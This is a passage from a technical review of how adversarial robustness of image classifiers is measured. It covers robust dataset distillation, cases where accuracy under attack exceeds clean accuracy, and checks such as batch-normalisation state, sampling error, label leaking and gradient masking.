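Later researchers treat robustness as something distillation must be designed to produce. In *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories*, Lai, Ding and colleagues (2025) start from the view that models trained on distilled sets are vulnerable in much the same way as models trained on the original data. They wanted a small set on which ordinary training would produce a robust network, so that users wouldn't need adversarial training.

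Their method extends MTT. It records the weights of a network training on the full data, θ₀, θ₁ and so on. It then starts a second network from θₜ, trains it for a few steps on the synthetic pictures to reach weights θ′, and adjusts the pictures to reduce

‖θ′ − θₜ₊ₘ‖² / ‖θₜ₊ₘ − θₜ‖²

The loss is small when a few steps on the synthetic pictures lead to the same place as m recorded stages of training on the real ones. The obvious way to add robustness is to record the path of an adversarially trained network instead. When Lai and colleagues did this, clean accuracy fell and robustness did not improve. They found that weights change much faster in adversarial training, which makes the path hard to imitate. Recording a running average of the weights smooths the path:

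new average = α × old average + (1 − α) × current weights

With the smoothed path, they report better robustness at competitive clean accuracy. They tested CIFAR-10 sets of 10 and 50 pictures per class with ten-step PGD at 4/255. That budget leaves plenty of room for improvement. In DD-RobustBench, models trained on unmodified MTT sets of those sizes kept 4.54% and 1.84% accuracy under PGD, and models trained on the full data kept 1.10%. The failed first attempt shows that a small synthetic set doesn't automatically pass on the robustness of the training it imitates, let alone create new robustness.

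Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*, go further and warn that heavy compression may hurt robustness, by reducing the variety of the pictures and the margins they produce. Their method, C²R, attacks pictures during distillation and works first on those with the smallest margin after the attack. A second loss term pulls each picture's internal features towards those of its attacked version and pushes them away from other classes. They report robust accuracy on average 2.8% above earlier robust methods. Their CIFAR-10 results include:

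| Pictures per class | Clean | PGD, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.04% | 23.84% | 21.20% | 13.36% | 4.17% |
| 10 | 48.31% | 29.12% | 18.95% | 2.31% | 0.88% |
| 50 | 64.73% | 27.04% | 22.49% | 3.56% | 2.58% |

Even the effect of set size depends on the attack. As the set grows from 10 to 50 images per class, accuracy at 2/255 falls by two points under PGD but rises by three and a half under AutoAttack. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to denser synthetic sets overlapping more near the class boundaries, but that explanation doesn't fit the rise under AutoAttack, which is the stronger attack.

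C²R's lead is also smaller under AutoAttack. At ten pictures per class, it beats the best competing method in the study by more than five points under PGD but by 0.44 under AutoAttack. The study leaves out IDM, which was not designed for robustness. In DD-RobustBench, IDM's accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255 was 20.82%, 22.63% and 21.92% with 1, 10 and 50 pictures per class, and its clean accuracy was higher than C²R's at every size. The two papers trained their networks somewhat differently, so small differences mean little, but C²R has no clear advantage over IDM at 2/255.

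At 8/255, the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget, C²R's best accuracy under PGD is 4.17%, less than half the 10% that a classifier would score by always giving the same answer. Tsipras and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which used all 50,000 training images, scored about ten times as high as C²R at the same budget.

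## What the cases share and which checks tell them apart

Two more studies, both from 2025, also found higher accuracy under attack than on clean images. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested defences that compress and rebuild each picture before it is classified. One of them, Hyperprior, had 78.73% accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures and 78.84% under PGD. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, a linear classifier correctly labelled 84.8% of blank ballot bubbles after printing and scanning, and 98.4% when the printed bubbles carried an attack. The table lists both studies with the earlier cases. Its last two rows are small-data results in which the attack lowered accuracy.

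| Case | Training examples | Test examples | Attack | Change in accuracy (points) | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operiano and colleagues, reduced CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 1,000 | PGD on another network, correct label | +9.7 | Probably opposed gradients |
| Kurakin and colleagues, ImageNet | Over 1 million | 50,000 | FGSM on the same network, correct label | +12.1 | Label leaking |
| He and colleagues, CIFAR-10 after collapse | 50,000 | 10,000 | FGSM on the same network, correct label | +23.4 | Label leaking, perhaps also unfamiliar clean pictures |
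| Zhao and colleagues, CIFAR-100 after collapse | 50,000 | 10,000 | Noise, then FGSM on the same network, correct label | +8.0 | Probably unfamiliar clean pictures |
| Diallo and Patras, speech | Part of 60,000 clips | Speech Commands test clips | PGD with a wrong gradient | +12.1 | Coding fault, though the size of the rise is unexplained |
| Tsipras and colleagues, fives and sevens | 11,686 | 1,920 | PGD on the same classifier, correct label | +4.6 | Probably a misprint |
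| Räber and colleagues, Hyperprior | Over 1 million | 50,000 | PGD on the whole model, correct label | +0.1 | Gradient masking, probably with chance |
| *Busting the Paper Ballot*, printed bubbles | Up to 373,000 | 500 | Improved PGD on the classifier alone, before printing | +13.6 | Unknown |
| Wu and colleagues, distilled CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10,000 | AutoAttack at 1/255 | −6.3 | Not reversed |
| Clarysse and colleagues, birds | 20 | Waterbirds test photographs | Every one of 65 brightness levels | −19 or worse | Not reversed |

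A small training set is neither necessary nor sufficient for adversarial accuracy to exceed clean accuracy. Among the cases where it did, only Operiano and colleagues had deliberately cut their training set, and they kept 10,000 images. The models trained on 10 and 20 images lost accuracy under attack, although the methods used to score them would have hidden any rise.

Apart from the probable misprint, the reversed cases all involved weak or misdirected attacks. Stronger attacks reduced accuracy to below 1% in each of four cases, namely Sabre, Hyperprior, the network of Zhao and colleagues, and that of He and colleagues.

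A small training set can still make adversarial accuracy more likely to exceed clean accuracy, because the model misclassifies more clean images that a perturbation could correct. Researchers who work with little data may also use small test sets. Operiano and colleagues cut the CIFAR-10 test set from 10,000 images to 1,000, which more than triples the sampling error.

The checks below run from the cheapest to the most expensive.

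### Test points, model state and counting

The first check is to run the clean and attacked evaluations on the same images in the same order, and save the model's answer for each one. This requires no new attack. If adversarial accuracy no longer exceeds clean accuracy, the difference came from the choice of images, the labels or the way correct answers were counted.

The ballot study shows that attacked accuracy can exceed clean accuracy just because the two are measured on different examples. Its clean accuracies come from the full validation set, but its attacked accuracies come from 1,000 bubbles that the model had already classified correctly. One network has 99.95% clean accuracy and 100% accuracy at the smallest attack budget, because the attack changed no answers and the attacked set left out the network's few errors.

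The same selection might explain the 13.6-point rise on printed bubbles. The linear classifier got 437 of 500 blank bubbles right before printing and 424 right after. If all 424 were among the 437, its accuracy on those 437 would be 97.0% without an attack, close to the 98.4% under attack. This is only a guess, and printing may also have made the faint attack pattern harmless or helpful.

Räber and colleagues ran their slowest attacks on only 5,000 pictures and recalculated clean accuracy on those same pictures, which gave 79.20% instead of the full-set 78.73%. Hyperprior's accuracy under attack at 8/255 was 79.18%, slightly below the recalculated clean accuracy. Compared with the full-set figure, it would have appeared almost half a point above clean accuracy.

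The model must also be in the same state in both runs. A common fault involves batch normalization, a type of layer that rescales each of a network's internal values:

output = (value − mean) / standard deviation

During training, a batch normalisation layer uses the mean and standard deviation of the current batch of images. During testing, it should use fixed averages stored during training. If the researcher forgets to switch the model to evaluation mode, its prediction for one image depends on the other images in the batch.

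Batch normalisation in training mode can cancel an attack because the layer subtracts the current batch's mean instead of a stored one. Suppose a batch contains two pictures with internal values 1 and 3, the stored mean is 2, and the standard deviation is 1 in both modes. The layer's outputs are −1 and +1. An attack then lowers both values by 1.5. With the stored mean, the outputs become −2.5 and −0.5, so the second output changes sign. In training mode, the mean also falls by 1.5, so the outputs remain −1 and +1.

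In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) found unfrozen batch normalization layers in the evaluation of a published CIFAR-10 defence. When they froze the layers and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. Because they made both changes together, the result does not show how much of the fall came from freezing the layers.

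The fault could put adversarial accuracy above clean accuracy if the attacked run used training mode and the clean run did not. Small training sets might make this worse, since fewer batches per epoch mean fewer updates to the stored averages, and poor averages lower clean accuracy. Classifying a few pictures alone and again within different batches would test for the fault. If it is absent, the outputs should be identical apart from tiny rounding differences.

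### Clean accuracy from 10,000 pictures, attacked accuracy from 500

Suppose a paper measures clean accuracy on 10,000 pictures and, because attacks are slow, adversarial accuracy on a separate random draw of 500. If p is the true accuracy and n the number of pictures in each case, the difference between the two figures has a standard error of

√( p_clean(1 − p_clean)/n_clean + p_adv(1 − p_adv)/n_adv )

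With a true accuracy of 60% in both cases, this gives

√( 0.24/10,000 + 0.24/500 ) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points. The 500 attacked pictures contribute 95% of the variance, so adding more clean pictures would hardly help. The table shows how often chance would reverse the order if clean accuracy is truly 60%.

| True fall under attack | Standard error of the difference | Chance of a reversed ordering |
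|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2.2 points | 50% |
| 2 points | 2.3 points | 19% |
| 5 points | 2.3 points | 1.4% |
| 10 points | 2.3 points | 0.0006% |

Attacked accuracy above clean accuracy is therefore unsurprising when the attack is weak and the two are measured on different samples. A large gap is harder to attribute to sampling error. With these sample sizes, 53% clean and 63% attacked accuracy would differ by about 4.5 standard errors.

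Drawing the 500 attacked pictures from the same 10,000 used for clean accuracy reduces the standard error of the gap only from 2.2 to 2.1 points, because the clean figure still includes 9,500 pictures that the attacked figure leaves out. Recalculating clean accuracy on the same 500 removes differences in difficulty between the samples, so only pictures that switch between correctly and incorrectly classified contribute to the gap. If a harmless perturbation switches 20 pictures at random, the standard error falls to √20/500, or 0.9 points.

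If clean and adversarial accuracy are measured on the same test set, with worst-case scoring for the latter, adversarial accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, even by chance, however small or large the test set is.

### Gains, losses and the option to do nothing

The saved answers also give the number of gains and losses, and the paired test applied earlier to the reduced CIFAR-10 set shows whether gains exceed losses by more than chance. Hyperprior's net gain was 55 pictures, or 0.11% of 50,000. If the attack changed whether more than about 760 pictures (only 1.5% of the total) were classified correctly, that gain is within two standard errors of zero. The number of such changes can't be calculated from the accuracies alone.

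The next step is to rescore every picture, counting it as correct only if the model classifies both the clean and attacked versions correctly. If adversarial accuracy still exceeds clean accuracy, there must be an error in the pictures, model state or arithmetic. If the reversal disappears, as it should, the original attack was not worst-case, but we still need to explain why it raised accuracy.

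The same scoring works for several attacks, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. Suppose one attack breaks pictures 1 to 40 of 100 and another breaks pictures 31 to 70. Each alone leaves 60% accuracy, but together they break 70 pictures and leave 30%.

The attack program may discard successful adversarial images. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries returned the last image in the search, even when an earlier one had fooled the model. On one defence with a very irregular loss, this happened for 23% of the images. An attack should keep the most harmful image found and include the clean image among the candidates.

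AutoAttack can also distort transfer tests because it returns the original picture when it finds no adversarial example. This doesn't matter when the researcher scores the model that was attacked. But if AutoAttack fails on 30% of pictures for the reference network and the researcher passes all its outputs to another network, 30% of the pictures the second network receives are clean. Its "accuracy under transfer attack" is then partly clean accuracy. Researchers can detect this by counting the pictures that the attack left unchanged.

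### Changing the label and the direction

If there are too many gains to explain by chance, a few more attack runs can narrow down the reason. They should use the same model, images and budget, and change one thing at a time.

| Change to the attack | Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the attack with random noise | Accuracy still rises | The model does better on disturbed inputs in general |
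| Use a randomly chosen label | Answers move towards that label | The perturbation conveys the supplied label |
| Use the model's own prediction as the label | Accuracy rises | The attack pushes wrong answers away from the wrong class |
| Reverse the sign of each step | Accuracy collapses | The original attack moved inputs in a helpful direction |

The label swap gave the clearest evidence of label leaking in He and colleagues' network, though opposed gradients could also make the network's answers follow a supplied label. Checking which network the attack was computed on can tell the two apart. Label leaking on an FGSM-trained network should largely disappear when the attack takes many small steps on that network. Opposed gradients arise only when the attack is computed on a separate reference network, and an attack computed directly on the target should greatly reduce its accuracy.

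Kurakin and colleagues recommended computing attacks from the predicted label because this prevents them from leaking the correct one. But it can also make an attack raise accuracy. If a model misclassifies a cat as a dog, an attack computed from the predicted label pushes the output away from "dog", which may change it to "cat". Zimmermann and colleagues traced the overestimated robustness of a defence called EMPIR to this problem. The attack code was correct, but the evaluation supplied predicted labels, so the attack corrected some of the model's errors. Switching to the correct labels drastically lowered robust accuracy.

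The predicted label is therefore useful for diagnosis, while a robustness score needs the correct one.

### Is the attack strong enough?

A stronger white-box attack tests whether the apparent robustness is real. Single-step FGSM is too weak for this, and PGD can be too if the number of steps is chosen arbitrarily. Räber and colleagues attacked another compression defence, a high-realism version of CRDR, with increasing numbers of steps at 4/255. Its accuracy was 36.10% after 10 steps, 20.84% after 100 and 19.22% after 400. Most of their main results used 10 steps, so those results probably overstate this defence's robust accuracy by a factor of almost two.

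For Hyperprior, even 400 attack steps had almost no effect. The researchers then replaced the gradient through the defence with a random vector. At 16/255, accuracy was 77.84% with the real gradient and 76.58% with the random vector, so the real gradient was no more useful to the attack than a random vector. They also took gradients from a second network trained to imitate the defence, and this attack reduced accuracy to 0.98% at 4/255.

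A gradient-free attack, which uses only the model's outputs, can also detect masked gradients. It normally lowers accuracy less than a white-box attack does because it uses less information. If it lowers accuracy more, something is wrong with the white-box attack.

AutoAttack, still the usual yardstick in 2026 papers, combines both kinds. Croce and colleagues describe its four attacks, which run in this order:

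1. PGD with automatic step sizes and the cross-entropy loss.
2. The same PGD with a loss based on differences between the model's raw scores.
3. A targeted attack, FAB, that looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.
4. Square Attack, a gradient-free method that changes square patches at random.

RobustBench, which ranks models by their AutoAttack results, excludes models that generally have zero gradients, contain random components or solve an optimisation problem for each input. Croce and colleagues found that AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even for a model that satisfies these rules. On one such model, Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than ten points after the white-box attacks had finished. Running Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one reduced accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

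AutoAttack is unsuitable for studying the gains because it never attacks images that the model already gets wrong. For example, it can show that a model with 63% accuracy under some attack has a robust accuracy of 10%, but not why that attack raised accuracy.

### When the gradient rounds to zero

The ballot study shows how an attack can fail on a model with no defence. The classifiers only had to decide whether a bubble was marked or blank, and many became extremely confident. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a model's two raw scores is

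(probability of "marked", probability of "blank") − correct label

where the correct label for a mark is (1, 0). For one mark, a network called ResNet-20 gave raw scores of about 49.2 and −48.6. The probability of "blank" should then be e⁻⁹⁷·⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. The software rounded this to zero, the probabilities became exactly (1, 0), and the gradient disappeared.

For a similar mark, the scores were 18.5 and −18.1, and the probability of "blank" was about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is still not zero. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient works as well as a large one.

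The fix was to replace the cross-entropy loss with the difference between the two raw scores, which is not computed from the rounded probabilities. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 bubbles that each network had classified correctly. SimpleCNN is a small convolutional network. The simpler training set contained only clearly blank or filled bubbles, and the harder one added ambiguous marks.

| Network and training set | Loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
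|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, simpler | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20, simpler | Score difference | 100% | 99.5% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, harder | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20, harder | Score difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SimpleCNN, harder | Cross-entropy | 100% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
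| SimpleCNN, harder | Score difference | 100% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the gradient is zero, PGD returns the image unchanged or changed only by its random start, so a zero gradient alone should not raise adversarial accuracy above clean accuracy, and a rise of ten points needs another cause.

The table also shows why an evaluation should raise the budget until the attack must succeed. At 255/255, an attacker can replace any picture with any other, so robust accuracy must be zero for any model that gives more than one answer. The cross-entropy results in the first, third and fifth rows therefore cannot be the models' true robust accuracy.

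Carlini and colleagues suggest that accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing under large changes, and that an unlimited attack should succeed every time. With two equally common classes, guessing gives 50%. Checking only that accuracy fell to this level would have missed the fault in the cross-entropy attack on SimpleCNN, which reached 50% at 16/255 and then stopped working. At that budget, the attack with the score-difference loss made the model classify every blank bubble as marked but changed none of its answers for marked bubbles.

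### Checklists and automated tests

Carlini and colleagues published a checklist in 2019 that covers many of these points. They ask researchers to verify that an attack with many steps lowers accuracy more than an attack with one, that doubling the number of steps changes little, and that larger perturbation budgets never raise accuracy. For some evaluations, they also suggest trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per image. They warn that the items are "neither necessary nor sufficient", because an ineffective defence could satisfy all of them and some of the strongest defences of the time did not.

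Pintor and colleagues turned part of this advice into a program that watches an attack as it runs. It reports six warning signs:

| Warning sign | Test |
|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is exactly zero or its calculation fails |
| Unstable loss | The loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points very near the picture |
| Discarded success | The search found an adversarial example but returned a harmless picture |
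| Unfinished search | The best loss improved by at least 1% of its range during the last ten steps |
| Failed transfer | The picture fools the substitute model but not the target |
| Failed unlimited attack | The attack fails even without a budget |

The test program's warnings can show how to improve the test. One published defence, a group of networks trained to disagree, had 48% accuracy under ten steps of PGD. The program warned that the search was unfinished, and increasing the number of steps to 100 reduced accuracy to zero.

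In the reduced CIFAR-10 case, the failed-transfer warning should appear on many images, since the attack fooled the reference network far more often than the target. Label leaking could trigger none of the six signs. When FGSM is run on a collapsed network, the gradient can be non-zero and the loss smooth nearby, and the sign for an unfinished search doesn't apply because FGSM takes only one step. Comparing FGSM with PGD, as the checklist recommends, would reveal label leaking immediately.

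The checks can also raise false alarms. Pintor and colleagues examined six RobustBench models, and the failed-unlimited-attack warning appeared for all of them, on two to ten of the ten pictures tried. Their conclusion that these evaluations are unreliable may be too strong, because an attack can get stuck far from the original picture and still search well within a small perturbation budget. Missing a flawed evaluation is a more serious error, and Pintor and colleagues warn that the absence of warnings does not prove robustness.

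The binarization test of Zimmermann and colleagues asks whether an attack can find an adversarial example that certainly exists. For each test picture, it works as follows:

1. Create 999 randomly altered versions well inside the perturbation budget, and usually one version at its edge.
2. Keep all of the network's layers except the last. Train a new last layer to answer "inside" for the original picture and the 999 versions, and "edge" for the remaining one.
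3. Check that the new classifier gets all these pictures right. The edge version is then an adversarial example for the original picture.
4. Run the original attack and record whether it finds that example or another one.
5. Try a similar number of random changes, to make sure that the task is not too easy.

An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the pictures. The researchers tested the original evaluations of 13 defences, and 11 failed. The original attack on the defence with unfrozen batch normalization succeeded on 4% of the pictures, and the repaired attack on all of them.

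The test cannot detect gains because each new classifier starts out classifying its picture correctly. The faulty EMPIR evaluation passed for this reason, since the predicted and correct labels always matched in the test. Another faulty evaluation passed because the task was too easy; random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time. Four improved attacks failed the test even though they had broken the defences they targeted, so a failure shows only that an attack could be better.

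More recent tools try to automate the whole evaluation. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) combines more than 50 attacks with a screening stage that takes about 12 seconds of computing per model, compared with 360 for AutoAttack. The paper reports that the screening detects 92% of cases of gradient masking. This is weak evidence, because Talluri chose the threshold to reach that rate on 12 known cases.

One of AUTO-ART's three screening signals is also poorly suited to the ballot networks. It indicates masking when the average size of the gradient is above 0.1, but these networks' gradients were often exactly zero. AUTO-ART reports masking if at least two signals indicate it. Because this one can't detect zero gradients, both of the others, which include a comparison of white-box and gradient-free attacks, would have to indicate masking.

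In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence, cannot be automated. They defeated 13 published defences with well-known techniques, but no single strategy worked on all of them. Their argument is convincing for fixed collections of attacks, but it applies less clearly to language models that read a defence's code and write an attack for it. Talluri cites success rates of 13% and 21% for such systems on real research code in 2025, and newer models probably do better.

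### Retraining on several random subsets

If the gains remain after all the checks that need less compute, only retraining can show whether the small training set caused them. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, enough for five separate subsets of 10,000 with equal numbers from each class. An evaluator can train one network on each subset and test all five on the same 10,000 test images, so that differences in test difficulty don't affect the comparison.

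Each trained network counts as one observation. If adversarial accuracy exceeds clean accuracy by 4, 7, 1, 6 and 2 points in five networks, the mean gap is 4.0 points, with a standard deviation of 2.5 and a standard error of 1.1. If the true mean gap were zero, chance would produce a mean this far from zero in about one in 40 such experiments. Treating the 50,000 pictures across the five tests as independent observations would make the result look far more certain than it is.

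If the gap appears on only one subset, the original result probably depended on those pictures or on that training run. Training several networks on the same subset from different random starts would show which. If all five subsets show a gap, the next check is to repeat the experiment with 20,000 and 50,000 pictures. If the gap stayed the same size, scarce data would not be the cause.

Everything else has to stay the same, including the reference network, which Operiano and colleagues changed along with the amount of data. The number of training steps also matters, because 20 passes through 10,000 pictures give the network a fifth as many updates as 20 passes through 50,000. A difference between the two could therefore come from shorter training.

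If the gap shrinks on larger training sets, the reversal could be due to the small number of training examples or just to the low clean accuracy that comes with it. One test is to train a network on the full data, stop early when its clean accuracy matches that of the small-data networks, and attack it in the same way. If it shows the same gap, low accuracy is enough to explain the reversal.
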